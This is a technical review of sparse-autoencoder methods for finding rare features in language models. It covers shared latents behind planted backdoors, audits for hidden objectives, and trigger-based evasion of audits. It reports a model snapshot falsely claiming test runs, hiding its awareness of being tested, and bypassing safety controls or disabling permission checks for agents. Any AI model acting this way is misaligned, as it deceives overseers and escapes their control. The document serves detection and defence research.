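A search would be easier if many backdoors used the same latents, because researchers could identify those latents using backdoors they had planted, then look for them elsewhere. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026). For each backdoor in Qwen3-8B, they ran a clean and an altered version of the model on the same triggered prompts and ranked about 65,000 latents by how much their average activation differed between the two.

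They used three backdoors to choose latents. The first made the model comply with harmful requests, the second made it insert a fixed hostile phrase, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five latents were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors. Choosing each top ten at random from the dictionary would produce fewer than 0.01 such latents on average, so the overlap is not a coincidence.

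The researchers had the triggers, and their comparison used only prompts that contained one. In the two-by-two design, the difference they measured is the interaction plus the effect of the altered weights alone. The trigger hardly affects the weight-modified latent in the earlier example, yet that latent would score 9.8 − 2.8 = 7.0, about half the interaction latent's score. Some of the five shared latents could therefore reflect changes that several kinds of fine-tuning make to the model, whether or not the trigger is present.

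Interventions provide better evidence that these latents matter. The researchers suppressed each latent on triggered prompts and strengthened it on clean prompts. The table gives results for three of the latents on four backdoors that the researchers did not use to select them. The first figure in each cell is the reduction in the backdoor's success rate when they suppressed the latent, and the second is how often the behaviour appeared on clean prompts when they strengthened it.

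| Behaviour under the trigger | Latent 3459 | Latent 25828 | Latent 33881 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 0% / 1% | 100% / 39% | 44% / 11% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 14% / 78% | 81% / 0% | 79% / 13% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by fine-tuning | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 96% / 76% |
| Wrong sentiment, planted by editing weights | 22% / 10% | 5% / 13% | 42% / 30% |

A latent can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. Strengthening latent 3459 produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of clean prompts, but suppressing it had no effect on the fine-tuned backdoor, so the trigger must also be able to act through something else. Latent 25828 showed the reverse pattern for harmful advice. Transfer was weakest for the backdoor planted by editing weights directly, and Mahmoud and colleagues accept that some backdoors may use other mechanisms.

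Since the same latents respond to unrelated triggers, none of them can be a conjunction feature for one particular trigger. They resemble the routing latents in Gaperon more than the detectors. Auditors might therefore be able to watch a few common latents instead of finding a separate rare one for each trigger. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier on latents from the harmful-requests backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Across six models, it ranked a random triggered prompt above a random clean one 60% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier does transfer, but far too weakly to pick out triggered prompts that make up one in a million.

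The shared latents may be more useful for preventing backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues removed the five directions from the model's activations while fine-tuning it on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the success rate of the harmful-advice backdoor from 89% to 2% and that of a sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%. In a small Gemma model, the harmful-advice rate fell only from 32% to 29%. This defence does not require knowing the new trigger, but it has to be in place during the training that plants the backdoor, so it would not reveal a backdoor in a finished model.

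### Audits without a known trigger

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes an exercise in which some of the company's researchers gave a model a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, its training documents described reward models as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong.

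Three teams found the objective, using methods that included SAE latents, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model and read the answers, did not. The organisers had planted the objective, so they knew that this team had missed it. But the objective affected answers to many common kinds of request, so the teams did not need to find a rare trigger. Because the teams used several methods, the result also doesn't give a success rate for latents alone.

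Developers have since applied similar tools to models they intend to release, and report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's tests. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic identified the causally important ones with gradient attribution, the method that ranked ineffective readout latents highly in Gaperon.

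A companion summary, *Section 4b*, describes an automated system that used latents for concepts such as deception, distress and awareness of being tested to monitor transcripts sampled during training. Unlike in the backdoor studies, the researchers selected these latents by concept, so a latent whose label leaves out its rare meaning may never be included. Even a correctly labelled latent will not fire if none of the sampled transcripts contains its trigger.

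Such analyses have found differences between what a model represents and what it writes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated the model was aware, while taking some reckless or destructive actions, that they were transgressive. By September, the company was using a different tool, natural language autoencoders, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These turn an activation vector into a written explanation instead of a list of active latents. Another Claude model compared these explanations with the transcripts to find differences.

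In one case, an early snapshot of the model wrote two strategies for a browser game and claimed that the second "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had no way to run code. The explanations for those tokens included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In other cases, the explanations indicated that the model took a situation to be a test, although it never wrote this down. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns a sign of significant misalignment.

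Anthropic's behaviour monitoring had already flagged the transcripts in this analysis as concerning. The tool could therefore help explain known incidents, but a behaviour that appears only under an unknown trigger would have to occur and be noticed before the tool could help explain it. Most of the flagged transcripts, and all the activations, also came from the early snapshot rather than the released model.

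Nobody can calculate what share of hidden behaviours these audits missed, because that would require a complete list of those behaviours. The number of tests gives only a rough idea of how rare a behaviour could be and still appear. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 investigations, most with many conversations. If each investigation had ten conversations, and a trigger occurred by chance in one conversation in a million, the audit would have had about a 4% chance of including the trigger at least once. If the trigger were an unguessable phrase chosen by an attacker, the chance would be practically zero.

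Monitoring of real use covers more text but can also miss behaviour that appears only under a trigger. Monitoring within Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That figure excludes behaviour that the monitors failed to recognise and behaviour whose trigger nobody has typed yet.

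## Methods aimed at rare and narrow features

Ordinary dictionary training is poorly suited to rare features because they seldom appear in the training text and omitting them barely changes the average error. Some methods therefore change the text, and others change the training objective. Researchers can also change how much text each activation vector covers, or compare two sets of inputs so that the features they share cancel out. If researchers already know which concept they are looking for, they can train a detector for it without a dictionary.

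### Text from a single domain

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, made rare features more common by selecting the training text. They started with a public dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B model and a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They used the seed and a search program to find 13.9 million tokens of related text in a large collection of web pages. They then trained the dictionary for another 1,000 steps on this text and, for comparison, trained a second copy on unselected web text.

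With keyword search, the dictionary did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics instructions and questions. Comparing embeddings, which reflect a passage's meaning and not only its words, worked better on both. At the same sparsity, the model predicted physics text better from the specialised dictionary's reconstructions than from the other copy's.

Muhamed and colleagues tested coverage of rare words by listing the ten next tokens that each latent promotes most, then counting how many tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered considerably more of the rare tokens. This is good evidence that it learned more about rare physics vocabulary, but it doesn't show that any latent fires only under a narrow combination of conditions.

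How much selection helps a conjunction depends on how often the conjunction must occur to get a latent. Templeton and colleagues found this threshold to be slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. If all 16,384 latents are alive, that is about 61 occurrences per million tokens. The table applies this threshold to two invented conjunctions. The first is "the" in a question about physics, and the second adds a fourth condition that holds 1% of the time.

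| Share of physics in the training text | Three conditions, per million tokens | Four conditions, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 250 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 500 | 5 |

The three-part conjunction reaches the threshold when physics makes up about 12% of the text. If such conjunctions have to be 7.4 times as common as single words, as in the earlier L1-penalty calculation, the required share rises to about 90%. The four-part conjunction doesn't reach the threshold even in pure physics text, where it would need a dictionary with about 200,000 live latents. These estimates may be optimistic, because many other physics features also become more common in the selected text and compete for the same latents.

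Training only on physics text also has a disadvantage, because every token then meets the physics condition. The constant offset b can represent physics, so training doesn't push the dictionary to distinguish "the" in physics from "the" in general. A latent for the three-part conjunction would look like a latent for "the" in questions, and researchers would have to run it on other text to find out whether it fires only in physics.

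Selection also does not create new examples. A billion tokens of web text would contain the three-part conjunction 2,500 times, all in the 5 million tokens of physics text. Training on only those 5 million tokens saves much computation, but the dictionary still learns from the same 2,500 examples.

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether specialised dictionaries help to correct a biased classifier. The classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but its training examples included only male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. On a balanced test set, its accuracy for the worst of the four groups was 24.4%. The researchers then switched off the latents most responsible for the use of gender. They specialised the dictionaries on 8 million tokens that resembled five sample biographies. These are the worst-group accuracies:

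| Dictionary | Latents switched off | Latents switched off, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The 12.5-point advantage with full-sized dictionaries almost disappears once the classifier is retrained. It remains large for the small dictionaries, but that comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers made the small general dictionary by discarding seven eighths of the latents without further training, whereas they trained the specialised one on a further 8 million tokens. Some of the gain may come from the extra training. Gender is also a common concept in biographies, so the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

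### Giving more weight to large errors

Even selected text contains some features far more often than others. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the average loss over a batch with a tilted loss:

(1/t) × ln(average of e^(t × loss))

This is the ordinary average when t is close to zero, and close to the largest loss in the batch when t is very large. Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token, which contains a feature the dictionary lacks, has a loss of 5. That token has 0.1% of the influence on the next training step under the ordinary average, about 5% when t is 1, and almost all of it when t is 5.

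In a very small model, tilting reduced the largest errors on rare words and slightly raised the average error. On physics papers, it further increased the coverage of rare words and made labels better predictors of where the latents fire. It also made the latents broader, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as trading precision for recall. That trade may suit a monitor that has to detect anything unusual, but broader latents are worse for isolating a narrow conjunction.

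Tilting also can't help on a batch that doesn't contain the feature. Only about 1% of 4,096-token batches of general text would contain the three-part conjunction, while the average batch of pure physics text would contain two examples. Tilting is therefore more useful when combined with selected text. But it increases the influence of every badly reconstructed token, including garbled text that nobody wants a latent for. Muhamed and colleagues warn that large values of t can make training slower and numerically unstable.

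### Dividing out how often a feature occurs

Selecting text requires a known domain, but natural-gradient training does not. Plain gradient descent corrects rare latents slowly. BeFOND, the method that Vafaii and colleagues propose, compensates by dividing each correction by an estimate of how often the feature occurs. For a single feature with frequency p, learned direction d and true direction d*, the average change per step is:

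plain gradient: −η × p × (d − d*)

natural gradient: −η × (d − d*)

With a step size η of 0.1, plain gradient descent takes about 17 steps to halve the error for a feature that occurs on 40% of inputs, and about 14,000 steps for one that occurs on 0.05% of inputs. The natural gradient takes about seven steps for either. When there are many features, it divides by a matrix that also accounts for how often latents fire together.

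Vafaii and colleagues prove that the frequencies cancel exactly if the latents' activations are held fixed and the estimated frequencies match those in the batch. For very rare features, the second condition fails on almost every batch. A batch of 4,096 tokens usually contains no example of the three-part conjunction, and when it contains one, the conjunction is about 98 times as frequent in that batch as overall. The latent would get no correction on most batches and an unusually large one on a few. Its average speed would be right, but each correction would depend on a single token and whatever else that token contains.

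BeFOND also replaces the encoder, which usually computes one weighted sum per latent. It estimates the probability that each latent is present and revises these estimates several times, so that latents with overlapping directions compete. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to working out why a lawn is wet. Rain or a sprinkler could explain it, but a wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely. They prove that no single weighted sum can give the correct probability for a feature whose direction partly overlaps with another's. This could matter for rare features, because a common feature with an overlapping direction can otherwise cause many false detections.

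BeFOND achieved an F1 score of 0.95 on the rarest quarter of features in *SynthSAEBench*, probably largely because of how it learns directions. A related method that also revises its estimates repeatedly, but learns its directions with the standard Adam algorithm, scored 0.73, although the two methods also differ in other settings.

Vafaii and colleagues then trained dictionaries on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and tested how well the best single latent could detect each of 113 labelled concepts. With 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, BeFOND averaged 78.9% accuracy, against 77.4% for the best ordinary dictionary trained on the same amount of text. BeFOND needed only about 6 million tokens to match Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope dictionary, which had trained on 8 billion. The differences in detection accuracy nearly vanished when the detectors could use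 five latents. BeFOND had a larger advantage in a test of changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others (0.827 against 0.748).

These are improvements, but none of the tests on Gemma measured rare concepts separately. The three-part conjunction would occur only about 125 times in 50 million tokens, compared with 20,000 times in 8 billion, so using less text could miss rare features. BeFOND also needs more computation per token, because it revises its estimates repeatedly (ten times in the Gemma tests) and its corrections to the directions are more complicated. Vafaii and colleagues name this extra computation as its main limitation.

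### Keeping general latents intact

Matryoshka dictionaries and the C²R penalty address absorption. A Matryoshka dictionary consists of nested groups of latents, and training adds up the reconstruction errors of all the groups:

loss = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + … + |x − x̂ₙ|²

The first reconstruction uses only the smallest group, the next uses a larger group that includes it, and the last uses the whole dictionary. Suppose the latent for words that start with S is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. If the two features have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1, the smallest group's squared error on "short" is 1 when the S latent fires and 2 when it doesn't. Absorption therefore raises the loss by 1 on every "short" token, whereas in the earlier examples with an L1 penalty of 0.1, it lowered the loss by only about 0.06.

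Matryoshka training protects broad latents but could put rare features at a disadvantage. A latent in the smallest group reduces every error term, while one in the outermost group reduces only the last. On artificial data, any disadvantage seems manageable, because a Matryoshka dictionary scored 0.85 on the rarest quarter of features once its training included resampling.

Nesting also doesn't ensure that a dictionary learns the same latents each time it is trained. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to find a stable core of latents by training a Matryoshka dictionary on Gemma-2-2B seven times. After each run, they kept the latents that most influenced the model's next-token predictions and reused their encoder directions in the next run. They ended with 197 latents out of about 65,000. This procedure is unsuitable for narrow latents because it ranks each latent by the 99th percentile of its influence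 across sampled tokens, which is zero for any latent that fires on fewer than 1% of them.

The C²R penalty, from Jin and colleagues, works on pairs of latents. For each latent, it finds the one with the most similar decoder direction and adds:

ρ² × (size of latent 1 + size of latent 2)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if it is negative. A latent's size is the square root of the sum of its squared activations across a batch. If a batch has 100 words that start with S, ten of which are "short", and the S latent fires on all 100 with strength 1 while the "short" latent fires on ten, the sizes are 10 and 3.2. If the "short" latent absorbs its ten cases, the sizes become 9.5 and 4.5. Their total rises from 13.2 to 14.0, whereas the L1 penalty would fall. Absorption also raises ρ from 0 to 0.71, so the penalty that includes ρ increases from zero to about 7.

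In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, C²R reduced the absorption rate from 19.1% to 6.6%. The Matryoshka rate was lower, at 3.6%, but Jin and colleagues prefer C²R because it preserved the model's predictions slightly better (0.963 against 0.960, where 1 is perfect). Matryoshka's slightly lower score is worth accepting to nearly halve the absorption rate. C²R adds little training time, because the researchers apply it only at every fifth step and compare latents within random groups of 8,192.

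C²R pushes the directions of two latents apart with a strength that depends on how active both latents are. Jin and colleagues suggest that it therefore affects rare latents only weakly, but this may not hold when a rare latent has a common neighbour. Suppose "the in physics" fires once in a batch of 2,048 tokens and its closest neighbour, a general "the" latent, fires about 100 times, so that their sizes are 1 and 10. The rare latent is then pushed strongly away from "the", even if the model's own direction for the conjunction lies close to it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C²R may suppress distinct features with similar directions, but their experiments do not test rare conjunctions.

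### Conditions that last for many tokens

The topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the word changes. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2026) uses this difference to separate the two. The method reserves 20% of the latents for properties that persist across tokens. An extra loss term encourages these latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and different activations on different texts. Without the second requirement, the latents could satisfy the first by never changing. The other 80% can represent whatever remains.

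In dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, this made it easier to tell from the latents which subject a question was about and which question a token came from. The latents lost little information about parts of speech, and the reconstruction explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% to 76% for standard dictionaries. In a smaller model, comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy in identifying the source question by 11 points and lowered accuracy in identifying parts of speech by 10.

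Such a dictionary should be more likely to represent "the in physics" with two latents, a lasting one for physics and a brief one for "the". This helps if the model stores the two separately. If the model instead has a real conjunction feature, its latent would have to be among the unrestricted 80%, where the new loss term does not help find it.

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activation vectors over each conversation turn before training the dictionary. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a million conversations, which gave about 1.6 million averages from 266 million tokens. Training took an hour and a half on four H100 processors.

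In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The most active latents of an ordinary dictionary concerned digits and numerical reasoning, while the averaged dictionary had an active latent for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle. That latent also represents a narrow combination of conditions, but the combination applies to the answer as a whole.

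Averaging activations over a turn weakens features that fire on only a few tokens. A turn has about 168 tokens on average, so a feature with strength 1 on a single token has strength 0.006 in the average. A topic feature with strength 0.1 on every token keeps its 0.1, which is 17 times as much. Brief features do appear in a larger share of the training vectors. If its occurrences were scattered at random, the three-part conjunction would appear in about 420 of every million turns, compared with 2.5 of every million tokens. But the squared error from omitting a feature depends on the square of its strength, so the conjunction contributes only 1/168 as much to the average loss as it does when training on single tokens. A feature that lasts for whole turns contributes the same amount in both cases.

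Tests by Der and colleagues show the same trade-off. A language model read the labels of a turn's active latents and tried to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with the strongest latents of an ordinary dictionary and 73.9% of the time with the averaged dictionary. When it judged which labels described the turn more completely, it preferred the averaged dictionary's labels 79.7% of the time. It judged completeness against a summary of general properties such as content and tone, so missing a brief detail would have mattered little.

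A nested version is meant to keep both kinds of information. Half of its latents must reconstruct the average, and all of them together must reconstruct each token. Its error on single tokens was 0.167, compared with 0.162 for an ordinary dictionary. Its error on averages was 0.116, compared with 0.097 for the averaged dictionary. But about 99% of the 128 latents with the highest total activation over a turn came from the half for averages, so someone looking for a narrow latent would have to examine the other half separately.

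### Comparing two sets of inputs or two models

A rare feature is easier to find when two sets of inputs differ mainly in that feature, because the features they share cancel out. Suppose a researcher writes 20 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they ask a question, and looks for latents that are more active on the question in every pair. If either sentence in a pair were equally likely to have the higher activation, a latent would pass with a probability of about one in a million. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, about 0.03 would be expected to pass by chance, so even one success would be notable. How often the feature occurs in ordinary text doesn't matter for this test, as long as the dictionary has a latent for it.

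Anthropic used contrasting prompts in this way to isolate groups of relevant latents for the system card of its model Claude Opus 4.6. The company still says that studying transcripts through latents is unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations.

Researchers can also compare two sets of text without knowing in advance how they differ. Bhalla and colleagues used a public dataset of paired chatbot replies in which people had chosen the less harmful reply, and compared average latent activations on the chosen and rejected replies. Latents for crime and violence were more active on the rejected replies, as expected, but so were latents for formal language and quotations. Many of the chosen replies were a single irrelevant sentence, while the rejected ones complied with the request at length. A model trained on these choices might learn to prefer short or unhelpful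 answers.

This discovery is useful, but it concerned a difference that appeared in much of the dataset. If only one rejected reply in 1,000 contained a rare feature, the average activation of that feature's latent would differ by a thousandth of its usual strength. Differences due to length or style could easily be larger. Matched pairs avoid those differences, but only someone who already suspects the condition can write such pairs.

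Comparing two versions of a model on the same text removes the differences between inputs. Suppose the common features on a token have a combined squared strength of 50, and further training added a conjunction feature with strength 1. If their directions are perpendicular, the new feature makes up about 2% of the squared length of the activation vector. If nothing else has changed, it makes up all of the difference between the two models' vectors. A researcher could sort the tokens in a large text by the size of this difference and read those with the largest.

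In practice, further training shifts many activations slightly, as in the backdoor experiments by Zeng and colleagues, so a weak new feature may not stand out. The text must also contain the rare condition at least once. The comparison can only show what changed between the two versions, so if the model learned "the in physics" early in its original training, both versions will have it and it will cancel out.

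### Detectors for known concepts

Researchers who know which concept they want to detect can train a linear probe on the model's activations, using labelled examples. The concept's rarity in ordinary text is then no obstacle, because they can write as many examples as they need. To detect "the" in a question about physics, they could write a few hundred matching sentences and as many hard negatives in which one condition fails.

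*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large 2025 studies that compared dictionaries with such simpler methods. In one, Kantamneni and colleagues tested 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, they trained one probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on the latents of a dictionary for the same model. The dictionary probes did no better than the activation probes when labelled examples were scarce. A dictionary might have been expected to help there, because a single relevant latent could be enough, while a probe on activations has to find a suitable combination of many numbers. The dictionary probes also did no better when one class was much rarer than the other or when some of the labels were wrong.

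The other study, by Wu and colleagues, used 500 concepts and artificial texts written for each. Four simpler methods, including a plain probe and asking a language model directly, detected the concepts better than the dictionary did. Prompting and further training were also better than dictionary latents at making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

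Peng and colleagues' explanation for the detection results is that a dictionary's latents are computed from the activations, so they can't add information and usually lose some. This loss should be greatest for concepts that have no latent. The tests with one rare class don't measure that effect directly. They vary how many labelled examples belong to the class, but a class with few labelled examples may still be common in the dictionary's training text.

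Like any detector, a probe can succeed even if the model has no feature for the conjunction. It may also rely on something else the examples share, such as their length, unless the hard negatives rule this out.

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results, which came from tests where researchers supplied the concept, but argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. Sparse autoencoders have done well at tasks of this kind, such as finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. A probe can't do this, because someone has to choose its concept first. However, Peng and colleagues also mention newer studies in which dictionaries do better on known concepts.

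The argument is convincing for concepts of ordinary frequency. Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it as the answer, even if it is familiar, such as surprise in a headline. A concept that is both unknown and rare is harder to find, because the dictionary may have no latent for it. Training the dictionary on the text being studied may help here too. Peng and colleagues describe a dictionary for speeches in the US Congress that has latents for North Dakota and for people named Katie or Kathryn.

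Dictionaries and probes can also be used together. A latent that fires 20 times in a billion tokens is probably a poor detector, with an inaccurate direction and a badly placed threshold. But those 20 passages may be enough for someone to guess the condition. They could then write several hundred examples and hard negatives, and train a probe on the model's own activations. The probe's accuracy would then not depend on how well the dictionary had learned the feature.
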